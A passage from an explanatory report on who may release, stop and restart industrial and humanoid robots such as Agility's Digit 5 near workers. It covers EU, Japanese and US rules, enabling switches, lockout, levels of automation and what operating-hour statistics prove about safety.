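Neither article will apply to robots as the AI Act first provided. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postpones the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also moves machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add the relevant high-risk requirements, including those of Article 14, to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

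The Omnibus also lists the provisions the Commission must carry over, which cover the design of the AI system, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26. Unless later legislation adds an equivalent, a robot's maker will have to make oversight possible, but no EU rule specific to AI in machinery will require the employer to appoint someone with the training and authority to exercise it. National workplace law could fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets member states protect workers who use machines, as long as they do not require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation.

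For about eighteen months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements. Its existing safety requirements will still apply in full, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, where they exist. EUROGIP describes the Omnibus as an attempt to reorganise duties without eliminating them, and says its effect will depend on the delegated acts. This is a fair account of the manufacturer's duties, but the employer's duty under Article 26 has no assured replacement.

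The Omnibus also lets member states allow tests of such AI systems in real-world conditions, under national frameworks that must ensure a high level of protection. If a member state sets up a framework that covers such tests, a humanoid maker could gather evidence on a working floor before it completes its conformity assessment.

### Japan: from a power limit to a risk assessment

Japan once settled much of this question by motor power. Its Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to provide a railing, an enclosure or a similar measure when contact with an industrial robot could endanger workers. The legal definition of an industrial robot excludes machines whose drive motors are all rated at 80 W or less. In practice, robots with larger motors worked behind fences.

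On 24 December 2013 the labour ministry changed its official interpretation of Article 150-4, the fencing provision, but not the article's wording. An employer may now do without a fence if its risk assessment concludes that, with protective measures in place, contact would no longer endanger workers. The employer must record the result. The ministry also accepts unfenced robots designed, made and installed to ISO's robot standards, provided that the employer uses them under the intended conditions.

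The old practice was easy to enforce because an inspector could read a motor's rating plate, but it was crude. A weak motor can still push a sharp tool into someone's hand, and a powerful arm can be safe to approach if it stops early enough. The newer approach fits the hazard better but relies on the employer's judgement. An inspector who doubts that judgement has to work through the assessment and may need to measure the robot's stopping distance or contact force.

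### Who may send the robot down the aisle?

During operation, supervisors release robots within limits set at commissioning. The clause on transitions in ISO 10218-2 is written for the integrator who designs them. The employer decides which supervisor may use the controls the integrator provides.

The Machinery Regulation sets further requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", which appear to cover a humanoid that carries baskets between workstations but not an arm bolted to the floor. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which lets a person receive information from it remotely and give it a few orders, namely to stop, start or move to a safe position.

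The European Union attaches conditions to those orders. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive. Its control system must keep performing the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor has given an order, so a supervisor who starts the robot cannot order it to ignore a person in its path.

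In the warehouse example, this would let the supervisor start the humanoid from a control room if a camera showed her the whole aisle, but not if a rack blocked the camera's view. The rule defines supervision as "non permanent", so it does not require constant watching. It also sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor. A company could assign 20 humanoids to one person, provided each start met the conditions, and that person might have little time to study each view.

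Read strictly, the short list of permitted orders does not let the supervisor change the robot's route or send it into a new area. The supervisor could only start a task that the manufacturer had already assessed for the area where it takes place. It is less clear how the rule applies to fleet software that assigns robots to aisles automatically, or to a supervisor who stands beside the robot and uses the controls on it.

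The regulation requires the manufacturer of these machines to provide an enclosed zone, devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. It does not require a fence. Commissioning release therefore mainly determines whether people and a robot can share an aisle, and the supervisor decides when to use that permission.

In the United States, a separate voluntary standard covers employers that use mobile robots. ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) calls for employers to manage changes to both the robot application and its "current operating environment". For example, an employer would need to notice if a new rack blocked a scanner's view. OSHA's machine-guarding rule does not specify who should check the aisle before each release, so the employer has to decide this in its own procedures.

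### Restart and the worker's lock

American law gives the people at risk unusual power over restarting a machine after maintenance. Under OSHA's lockout rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, workers who service a machine must isolate it from its energy sources and secure the isolating device, usually with a padlock. If several people work on the machine, each attaches a personal lock, and it cannot restart until every lock is off.

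Before workers restore power to the cell, they must make sure that tools are out of the way, the machine is intact and everyone is clear. Each worker then removes their own lock. An employer may have somebody else remove it only if the worker is absent and there is a documented procedure for doing so. The employer must verify that the worker has left the site, make reasonable efforts to contact them, and ensure they know about the removal before they resume work.

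The lockout rule generally applies to servicing and maintenance, but not to minor tasks during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Someone who steps in briefly to clear a part may therefore rely on the interlocked gate alone, without a personal lock. The colleague at the control panel then decides when to restart.

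European rules rely more on the design of the controls. Directive 2009/104/EC, which covers the use of work equipment, requires a deliberate action on a control to restart a machine after a stop. Where necessary, the operator must be able to make sure from the main control position that nobody is in the danger zone. If this is impossible, the machine must automatically give a warning before it starts. Anyone inside then needs time or some means to get out of the way, which can depend on hearing the warning.

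When workers teach a robot movements inside its operating range, Japan's ordinance requires the employer to have written procedures that include how to restart the robot after an abnormal stop. The employer must also take steps to keep other people from using the start switch, such as putting a sign on it. In both Japan and the EU, the employer's procedure largely determines who may restart the machine, whereas a worker with a padlock can physically prevent a restart.

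### Robots that balance have no standard of their own

A humanoid maker cannot rely on ISO 10218 alone. The European edition of Part 1 includes a table matching its clauses to the 2006 Machinery Directive, in which BSI marks the directive's chapter on hazards due to mobility as "Not covered". The standard addresses stability, but this helps little with a machine that has to keep its motors running to stay upright.

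ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance actively, may not appear until mid-2028. The American project ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 covers the same kind of robot, but it is a technical report and can only offer guidance. Neither document would be binding law.

Without a dedicated standard, the maker has to decide how to assess a fall and how much risk is acceptable. In Europe, the maker's technical documentation must describe the other specifications it used to meet each safety requirement. A market surveillance authority can question those choices, but nobody needs to approve them in advance unless the robot belongs to a category that requires a notified body. In the United States, the employer has to meet the general duty to protect workers and will probably depend on the maker's evidence to do so.

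This gives companies like Agility a lot of influence over the decision. If Agility set up Digit 5 for customers as it did the earlier Digit at Schaeffler, it would design the robot, write much of the argument for its safety and prepare the customer's site. The customer could still refuse to remove the barriers, but it might lack the expertise to challenge Agility's fall tests. If Agility keeps to its timetable, it could sell Digit 5 in Europe before the EU's new AI requirements have to apply.

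### What may an operator decide alone?

An operator may stop the robot. None of the rules described here reserves the emergency stop for a particular person or requires a worker to get permission to use it. Workers may also refuse to go near a robot in some circumstances, though the legal protection is narrow. In the United States, workers are generally protected only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and have too little time to get help from OSHA. EU law protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger.

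An operator may start or restart the robot if the employer has authorised this and the conditions of the original risk assessment still hold. A supervisor may judge that an aisle is clear and send the robot down it, but she is not allowed to decide on her own that a scanner is unnecessary, enlarge the robot's work area or fit a tool that nobody has assessed. Those changes require a new risk assessment, and in the EU they may make her employer the legal manufacturer of the modified machine.

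The operator has no general veto over commissioning release. EU law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about health and safety, but not to get their agreement. An employer can therefore remove a fence even if someone who works beside the robot every day objects. That worker can press the emergency stop whenever the robot seems dangerous, but the employer's procedure determines who may restart it.

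## How is a human approval step designed?

A supervisor's authority over a robot protects people only if the robot cannot move without her approval. Engineers therefore build the approval step into the control system, so that someone has to turn a key, hold a switch or press a button before the robot can enter a space with people. Each device prevents only one kind of mistake. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on operating modes, single point of control, enabling devices and restart interlocks.

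### Choosing the mode and holding control

An operating mode is a set of rules that the controller applies together. In automatic mode, for example, an arm may run at full speed behind closed guards, while in manual mode it moves slowly so that a technician can stand near it. Based on the 2006 Machinery Directive, the automation firm Pilz lists minimum requirements for the switch that selects the mode. Each position must enable only one mode, turning the switch must not start the machine, and the chosen mode must override every other control function except the emergency stop. Designers usually make the switch lock with a key or a coded tag so that only people the employer has chosen can use it.

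A key-operated mode switch can serve as the approval step for operating release. Its "shared" position could both turn on the floor scanners and lower the speed limit, so that a supervisor cannot do one and forget the other. But the key shows only that she is allowed to turn the switch. She may turn it without checking the aisle for people, or leave the key in the switch, where anyone could use it.

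Single-point-of-control means only one control station can start the robot at a time. If the warehouse software sends the robot its next job while a technician is adjusting the gripper with a pendant, a hand-held control unit, the job can't start until the technician hands control back. This prevents someone who doesn't know the technician is there from starting the robot. Every emergency stop button still works. Single-point-of-control does not protect a second technician on the far side of the robot if the first one forgets about him and starts the robot.

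### A switch for a frightened hand

Technicians sometimes have to stand beside a moving robot with the guards open, for instance to teach it a new position. While there, they hold a three-position enabling device, a spring-loaded switch that lets the robot move only while the switch is held in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot.

ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* quotes the reason for the three-position design from an earlier edition of the American robot standard. Tests had shown that a person in an emergency may either release an object or hold on tighter. A two-position switch would keep the robot running if the person clenched it. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, cites the same reflex.

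When the technician relaxes their grip after a full squeeze, the switch passes back through the middle position, where it could briefly permit motion. Banner Engineering's *enabling device ed1g series* describes contacts that stay open during this return, so the technician has to let go and press to the middle again before the robot can move. Even then, the switch only permits motion, and a separate command normally starts it.

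This depends on the technician noticing the danger. Someone watching the gripper may keep holding the switch in the middle position while the robot's elbow swings towards a colleague. Manual modes usually limit the robot's speed to give people more time to notice. ABB's *JSHD4*, a product page for one such switch, recommends it for troubleshooting, programming and test runs where no other protection is available or feasible. Holding a sprung switch for an hour is tiring, and taping it in place would defeat its purpose. ABB offers an anti-tampering option.

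### Reset, restart and the padlock

After someone opens a robot cell's gate, a restart interlock keeps the robot stopped until a person resets the system, even if the gate closes again. Without the interlock, the robot could start if the gate swung shut with a technician inside.

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, separates the reset from the start. Pressing the reset button restores the protection and allows the controller to accept a start command, but must not itself cause motion. The button should be outside the danger zone, with a clear enough view to check that nobody is inside. If racks or machinery block the view, the standard suggests a second button within the zone. The worker walks in, checks the hidden corner, presses the inner button, walks out and presses the outer one within a set time.

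The walk makes it harder to reset the system without looking, but a worker who does it 20 times a day may stop looking anyway. A colleague could also slip in through the open gate during the last few seconds. ISO 10218-2 has other clauses on preventing people from getting trapped in the safeguarded space and protecting them from an unexpected restart.

In an open aisle with no gate, a robot that needed a manual reset each time somebody walked past would be stopped for much of the day. Whether a manual reset is needed usually depends on what the sensor covers. If a scanner can detect a person anywhere within the robot's reach, the robot may resume automatically when the area is clear. The system needs a manual reset if people can pass the sensor and stand where it cannot detect them, as they can behind a light curtain.

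With a personal lock, a worker does not have to rely on someone else's check. A technician who has padlocked the power off, as the American lockout rule requires during servicing, stays protected even if the colleague at the panel forgets that anyone is inside. The lock protects only workers who fit one, and someone who expects to be inside for ten seconds may not bother. Locking a wall breaker does not cut power to a battery-powered robot, so the robot itself needs a lockable isolating switch. A biped also has to be sitting or supported before anyone cuts its power.

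### Supervision from a distance

A fixed stop button is little use to a supervisor whose robot has walked 50 metres away. FORT Robotics' *Wireless Emergency Stop Hardware Manual* (2021) describes a hand-held button in constant two-way contact with its receiver, which triggers a stop if someone presses the button or the link fails. In January, FORT Robotics (2026) launched a wearable model that works from up to 200 metres away. An outside body has certified it to safety integrity level 3, roughly equivalent to performance level e.

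The certificate covers the equipment between the button and the stop command, but not how long a person takes to notice a problem or what they can see from a distance. At 200 metres, a standing adult looks about as tall as the full moon, and a crouching one may be hidden behind a pallet.

A supervisor can also send a command to the wrong robot. Robotics 24/7's *Safe and Secure Remote Machine Operation* describes a FORT handset that pairs with up to 30 machines and can switch them between manual and autonomous mode. A supervisor may believe she has taken control of the robot in aisle 4 when the handset is still set to the one in aisle 6. If all 30 machines were running and she divided her attention equally, each would get two seconds a minute. The pairing limit is a technical maximum and is little guide to how many machines one person can sensibly supervise.

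When FORT Robotics bought the remote-driving company Mapless AI in May, it claimed that one off-site operator could monitor several vehicles and intervene when needed while "keeping meaningful oversight intact" (FORT Robotics, 2026). That may be true for a few vehicles that seldom need help, but if two need help at once, the operator can drive only one of them.

### What does the pendant for Digit do?

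Agility's pendant combines an emergency stop and an enabling device in a custom holder that FORT makes for the tablet that controls Digit, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility and FORT Robotics Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Humanoid Robot Safety*. The two companies say Digit 5 will be able to work autonomously in normal operation. Customers will use the pendant to monitor the robot and as "a redundant manual override for safety purposes" during setup, maintenance or an unexpected situation.

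The pendant is therefore an approval step for only some kinds of movement. During setup, a technician can make the robot move only while someone holds the switch. The companies don't describe any requirement for someone to approve a trip down an aisle during normal work. A customer who wants a supervisor to approve those trips would have to build that step into the fleet software or the site's procedures.

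Agility Robotics' *Digit By the Numbers* promotes another use of the pendant on earlier Digit robots, as an easy way to move the robot between workcells, the company's name for its enclosed work areas. The robot is outside its barriers during that walk, so the worker with the pendant is making an operating release, even if the move seems routine. The worker also has to stay close enough to see the route but far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

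Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains how the company arrived at this design. At first, the third-generation Digit's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Agility then connected an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if communication with it failed. Engineers then put a safety controller inside the robot and made the robot come to a controlled stop if the connection was lost. They also added a pendant for the customer's staff.

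Agility judged that even this could not guarantee the safety of people around the robot, and kept every deployed Digit behind barriers. The pendant alone is therefore a poor argument for removing the barriers around Digit 5, and the case for removing them has to rest mainly on the new system for detecting people, which the pendant is meant to complement.

A less conspicuous part of the partnership, an "Offboard Safety Bridge" meant to connect Digit to safety equipment elsewhere in the building, may matter more for approval. If it works as planned, an integrator could presumably wire in a key switch at the end of an aisle, or a light curtain across it, so that the robot cannot enter until that equipment is in the right state. The agreement, which Koetsier covered on 1 October 2026, is only a memorandum of understanding, and the companies still have to negotiate the final contracts.

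### How much should the person decide?

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, proposed a scale for dividing decisions between people and computers in a 1978 report on undersea robots. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if the software determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

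Designs for operating release mostly fall at levels 5 to 7.

| Design | Level | If the supervisor does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each release | 5 | The robot waits | Frequent requests encourage hasty approval |
| Standing permission with a veto | 6 | The robot leaves after a countdown | The supervisor may miss the countdown |
| Automatic release with a human stop | 7 | The robot leaves at once | The supervisor has to react to a robot already moving |

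Approval is the safest of these when the supervisor is distracted, because the robot stays where it is, but it also takes the most work. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 robots, and each sends a request to leave its fenced area six times an hour. She gets 120 requests an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If checking the aisle properly takes 10 seconds, she spends a third of her time on approvals, with an average of 20 seconds between them. She will be tempted to approve requests before checking the aisle.

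A veto saves the supervisor only the button press. She acts only when something is wrong, but she has to look at the aisle to know whether it is, so a conscientious supervisor checks as much as before. If the employer's aim is to reduce the checking, it should admit that the release depends on the sensors and assess it on that basis.

With automatic release, the supervisor has only a stop button. As the separation example showed, a person who has to notice a problem, decide and press the button needs about 2.6 metres more room than an automatic system. The human stop can help when a robot is blocking an exit or has dropped its load, but the application has to be safe enough without it.

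Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared similar designs in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft by flying them manually, approving each of the computer's proposals, or letting the computer proceed unless they objected. The computer's advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others. Requiring approval had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives, but the effects on workload, awareness and trust varied with the other conditions.

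That result favours approval, but it comes from a simulation with a dozen participants, at most four aircraft, and no risk of a person stepping into their path. It also doesn't show how well a supervisor would judge the next release after approving 800 safe ones in a week.

### What does the supervisor see before she approves?

Parasuraman and his colleagues also distinguished four functions that a system can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For robots, this distinction matters more than the exact level of automation, because two approval steps can both be at level 5 for the choice of action and still give the supervisor very different roles.

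An approval step can show the approver either a live camera view of the whole aisle or a green symbol that means the software has found nobody there. If the detection network has missed a crouching picker, the symbol is still green and gives the approver no way to catch the mistake. An approver who checks the camera view has a chance to see the picker.

An approval step is most useful when the person has information that the robot lacks. A supervisor may know that a cleaning crew is about to enter, or that a temporary worker has not been trained. A good approval request could include questions about these things and leave distance measurements to the scanner. It should also name the robot, its load and its destination, because a supervisor who sees only "Approve?" on a screen with 20 robots could release the wrong one.

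### Who changes the level?

The right level of automation may change during a shift. An aisle that is empty at 3 a.m. may hold a dozen pickers at 8 a.m. In adaptable automation, a person changes the level, for example by turning the mode switch from automatic release to individual approval when the morning shift arrives. In adaptive automation, the system changes it, perhaps because its cameras detect more people or the supervisor has begun to respond slowly.

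With adaptable automation, the supervisor sets the level of automation herself, which keeps her in charge but adds a task when she is busiest. Adaptive automation removes that task by changing the level automatically, but she may then not know which level is in force. If the system has switched from approval to veto without her noticing, she may ignore a request because she thinks the robot will wait, when ignoring it now releases the robot.

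Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) tested the two approaches in *A comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation under different levels of environmental stress*. They trained 36 people for three hours on a simulated process-control task, then observed them for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some participants chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to events or to their performance.

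None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance. People who chose the level of automation themselves, known as adaptable automation, managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose level depended on their own performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. These results give an employer no safety reason to prefer one arrangement, though the more active involvement modestly favours adaptable automation. The task was also quite unlike supervising robots near people.

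For releases, dividing control between the system and a person seems more defensible than leaving every change to one of them. The system may reduce the robot's freedom on its own, by slowing it, requiring approval for each release or sending it back to the cage, but only a person may increase it. The warehouse loses some time if the system wrongly detects a crowd, but a wrongly detected empty aisle doesn't loosen any restrictions until somebody agrees. The display still has to announce every change, because a supervisor who misreads the robot's current level of freedom will be too cautious at some times and not cautious enough at others.

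### From the cage to the aisle in stages

An invented example shows how these devices fit together. A mobile manipulator (an arm on a wheeled base) moves bins of parts in a factory. It starts in a fenced cell, then shares one aisle with pickers while an attendant watches, and finally works there without one. The right-hand column shows which details come from standards and which the example adds.

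| | Fenced cell | Attended sharing | Unattended sharing | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry evidence | Risk assessment, tests of guards and interlocks | New risk assessment, measured stopping distances, tests of the scanners in the aisle | A log of attended shifts, reviewed stop by stop | ISO 10218-2 for risk assessment and validation; the log is the example's own |
| Approver | Integrator's safety engineer and plant manager | The same two people for the stage; a supervisor for each shift | The same two people for the stage; the supervisor can withdraw permission at any time | The example's own |
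| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | ISO 10218-2 for the separation formula; the speeds are the example's own |
| Task | All bins | Closed bins up to 10 kg, arm folded while driving | The same bins and the same aisle | The example's own |
| Expiry | At the yearly inspection | At the end of each shift | After 90 days | The example's own |

The layout determines the speed limit. This example assumes that the sensors and controller react in 0.2 s, that the robot brakes at 1.25 m/s², and that the three allowances in the separation formula total 0.3 m. For a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the required distance is about 3.7 m at the robot's full speed of 1.5 m/s and about 1.5 m at 0.5 m/s. If pickers can normally pass at a distance of 2 m, the robot can keep moving at 0.5 m/s, but at 1.5 m/s it would stop for nearly everybody.

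The robot's speed does not increase when the attendant leaves. Removing the attendant already takes away one protection, and raising the speed at the same time would also change the required distance. If a near miss followed, it would be hard to tell which change had caused it. A plant that wants a faster robot can request it later as a separate commissioning release.

The attendant watches one robot, stays within sight of it and carries a wireless stop button. Her job is to catch situations that the tests did not include, such as a strap hanging from a bin or a picker who makes the robot stop for fun. She cannot make up for weak scanners, because she would react too slowly. She records every time she presses the button and why.

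That record is the main evidence for the next stage. Suppose she stopped the robot 14 times in a month, 13 times because it was in a forklift's way and once because it kept driving towards a kneeling electrician. The forklift stops suggest that the robot needs a better route. The stop for the electrician means that the scanners missed a person, and the robot should go back to the cage until engineers find out why. A month with no stops of that kind is more encouraging, though how much it proves depends on how many people the robot encountered and in what positions.

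### What ends the permission?

A date in a procedure is easy to forget, so the engineers in this example store the permission in the safety controller together with the software version, the tool, the map of the aisle and the expiry date. The "shared" position on the mode switch works only while the software, tool and map match the stored ones and the permission has not expired. If the supervisor turns her key on day 91, after the permission has expired, the robot stays in its fenced cell.

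Expiry prevents the next departure and does not halt a robot halfway down the aisle, where it might block an exit. Four other events withdraw the permission early:

- A software update returns the robot to the cage until engineers have repeated the tests that the change could affect. An update to the system that detects people means repeating all the scanner tests. The automatic version check is the example's own.
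- A new tool requires a new risk assessment, since ISO treats the tool as part of the application. A gripper with sharper edges may be acceptable in the cell and never be acceptable in the aisle.
- A new layout means new measurements. The American standard for mobile robots asks employers to manage such changes. The controller may not detect them, so the supervisor checks the aisle against a photograph at the start of each shift, which is the example's own rule.
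- After a near miss the robot stops at once, and a technician drives it back to the cell with an enabling device. The permission ends for every robot with the same software, because they may all share the fault. This rule is also the example's own.

The rule on near misses may discourage pickers from reporting them, because someone whose report puts ten robots back in the cage may become unpopular. The plant can reduce this risk by letting anyone report anonymously and by keeping enough fenced work ready for the robots. Weakening the rule would be cheaper in the short run, but the fault would remain in the other nine robots.

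### Why may anyone stop the robot when few may release it?

Releasing a robot by mistake can lead to someone losing a hand, whereas stopping it by mistake usually wastes only a few minutes. Releasing it also requires more information. A picker who sees the robot heading for a colleague knows enough to press stop, but whoever releases it again has to know why it stopped, whether everyone is clear, and whether the scanners and brakes still work.

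Letting more people stop a robot makes a missed hazard less likely, but letting more people release it makes a wrong release more likely. If three workers can each press stop, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing a hazard in time, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If ten workers can each release the robot, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so wrongly during a shift, the chance of at least one wrong release is almost 10%. Real workers are not independent, since a rack that hides a hazard from one may hide it from all, but adding people still changes the risks in these directions.

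People can use their right to stop a robot only if a stop button is within reach. Agility Robotics announced an emergency stop on the Digit robot itself in March 2025, and the company's specifications place it on the back panel. To press it, a picker without a pendant would have to walk up behind a robot that might fall. Giving everyone in the aisle a wearable stop button would avoid this, but each wearer would need to know which robots it controls.

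Stopping a robot can also be harmful, as the cases of the biped in mid-step and the trapped limb showed. Frequent stops also lead to frequent restarts, and at each one somebody may press reset without looking. The remedy is to make stopping safer and to investigate why people keep doing it. Requiring permission to stop would prevent some restarts, but it would put at risk the person who has seen the danger and has no time to ask.

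## How can anyone tell that a robot is ready to share space with people?

Whoever signs a commissioning release has to predict how a robot will behave around people, often before it has worked around any. For an arm with a laser scanner, an engineer can base that prediction on measured stopping distances and known failure rates. For a humanoid that runs on learned software, there is much less of this information, and specialists are unsure what evidence to use instead.

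*Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the German institute Fraunhofer IPA, surveyed and interviewed 203 experts across Europe in winter 2024, including robot makers, integrators and companies that use robots. Only 97 answered the question about whether humanoids could work safely in their own facility. Of these, 54% expected additional safety challenges, 33% were not sure how to integrate humanoids safely, and 13% (about 13 people) expected no additional challenges. The institute combines the first two groups into a headline figure of 87%, but elsewhere it describes 83% as "unsure how to deploy humanoids safely", which matches none of these figures.

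Among participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% considered current safety technology inadequate for robots without fences. Of the 50 people who answered a question about what makes risk assessment difficult, 72% cited poor data and tools, and 60% cited a shortage of experts or the cost of hiring them. Fraunhofer IPA develops software for safety engineers, so it benefits from finding that they want better tools. The survey also recorded opinions from before Digit 5 existed. Still, an employer who asks an outside expert whether a humanoid is ready should not expect a confident answer.

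### What do 65,000 hours prove?

Agility's most prominent evidence is its robots' operating experience. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* credits Digit 4, the previous model, with more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. When Agility announced its merger, it said Digit had shown it could "operate safely and reliably in live production environments", according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. Agility's fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, but the Digit 5 announcement gives no value for it. Even if no serious event happened in those 65,000 hours, how much would that prove?

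Let r be the true rate of serious events per hour, and assume that it stays constant and that events are independent. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn). If r is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 65,000 hours, it gives an upper bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ serious events per hour, or one every 21,700 hours. The true rate could be far lower, since this is only the highest rate consistent with the record. But at the upper bound, a fleet of 150 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, would have nearly 14 serious events a year.

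| Upper bound per hour | Hours needed with no event | Time for 150 robots at 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,000 | 2.6 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |

A single serious event would raise the three in the formula to about 4.7, so the fleet would need 4.7 million hours to show a bound of 10⁻⁶. Agility says Digit 5 can work more than 20 hours a day. At that pace, 150 robots could accumulate 3 million hours in under three years, but they would have to be deployed first, and customers want an answer before they deploy them.

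### Which hours count?

The bound of 10⁻⁶ in the table is the ceiling for performance level d, which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, not how often people are injured. If a scanner fails in an empty aisle and a technician repairs it before anyone enters, nobody gets hurt. A robot can also injure someone while every component works as specified, for example if its network classifies a kneeling electrician as a box. An approver can use 10⁻⁶ to judge how much evidence 65,000 hours provides, but a robot that met the bound would not necessarily be safe.

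The conditions in which the robot logged its hours are a bigger problem. Because Agility has kept every deployed Digit behind barriers, Digit 4's hours provide almost no evidence of how a robot behaves when a picker steps out from behind a rack. The hours can still show how often a robot falls or drops things, because a barrier does not prevent either. At a GXO warehouse near Atlanta, Digit 4 moved 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) with about 98% accuracy while on task, according to Agility Robotics. If the robot mishandled the other 2%, that is about 2,000 totes. A dropped tote that is only a nuisance inside an enclosure could injure a picker in a shared workspace, so an approver would learn more from a list of those 2,000 cases than from the total hours.

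The 65,000 hours are also less varied than one might expect from the total. Spread over nearly three years, they are equivalent to about two and a half robots running around the clock. Claims Journal reports that Agility operates in nine customer facilities, and Digit 4 has mostly moved totes. Agility wants Digit 5 to unload pallets, feed machines, assemble kits of parts and inspect goods as well, and ten thousand more trips along the same route would provide little evidence about any of those jobs.

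Changes to the robot can make earlier operating hours irrelevant. Digit 5 has new legs, new sensors, a new safety architecture and a different computer, so Digit 4's record cannot be used to estimate how often Digit 5 falls or misses a person. Engineers can still use what they learned from Digit 4, such as a list of things that go wrong in warehouses. Every software update raises the same problem. If 150 robots each ran 2,000 hours a year and received an update every month, each version would accumulate only 25,000 hours. With no serious events, the bound for each version would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, worse than Digit 4's. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the robot's behaviour unchanged, but they have to show this for each update.

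Encounters are a better unit than hours for testing how well a robot detects people. The rule of three works the same way: if the sensors detect everyone in 30,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a miss is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a robot that passed 20 people an hour could still miss one every 500 hours. But a test team can use mannequins, or volunteers behind a screen, to stage encounters much faster than they happen by chance and to include difficult ones. The team should report each kind of encounter separately. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 encounters involved someone kneeling, the bound for kneeling people is one in 333, which is 30 times higher than the overall bound.

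### What can stand in for the missing hours?

Engineers usually calculate a safety device's failure rate through fault analysis. They list the ways each part can fail, trace the consequences and combine the known failure rates. They rarely rely on running the device until it fails, because this can take too long. Confirming the Siemens emergency-stop design's rate of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, for example, would take some 400 million hours without a failure. Fault analysis works for relays and switches, but not for balancing software without a known failure rate.

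Fault analysis is useful even without numbers because it can reveal a single fault that defeats two protections. According to Agility Robotics, Digit 5 detects people using an NVIDIA computer called IGX Thor. An approver should ask what the separate safety controller does if that computer freezes after sending a message that indicates the aisle is empty. In a good design, the controller stops the robot when the last message is too old.

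The next step is to cause the fault and observe how the robot responds. Testers can cover a camera, freeze a computer, cut a radio link or drain the battery in the middle of a step. Such tests often expose faults that the designers did not foresee, but they provide less evidence about reliability. After the 12 successful stops in Ding and colleagues' wireless test, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure was still 22%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure.

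Simulation allows far more trials than testing on real robots. Long and colleagues simulated 179,650 emergency stops, which would have destroyed many real robots. But the results depend on how accurate the simulator is. If it models the floor as dry concrete, even a million trials can't show how the robot would behave on a wet one. Simulated people also do only what a programmer thought to include. A test team can check the simulator by repeating a sample of the cases on a real robot, including some in which the simulated robot fell.

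Some situations will escape all these tests. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions, while safety depends on how it handles rare and ambiguous ones. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks a maker should be able to show how it learns from each unexpected failure, and who estimates that humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. Companies like iMerit stand to gain if robot makers agree, but an approver can easily apply the idea by asking the maker for its last ten unexpected failures and what it changed after each.

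Agility Robotics similarly aims to measure how its AI models perform, find the causes of their failures, and watch deployed robots for "model drift", a decline in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data. It gives no results for any of these aims yet.

### How a safety case fits the evidence together

A safety case turns this material into an argument. It starts with a narrow claim about one application, for instance that a certain robot, with a certain gripper and software version, can carry closed bins along aisle 4 while pickers work there. The engineers break that claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and state what would show it to be wrong. An invented safety case for the humanoid in the warehouse might include these:

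| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
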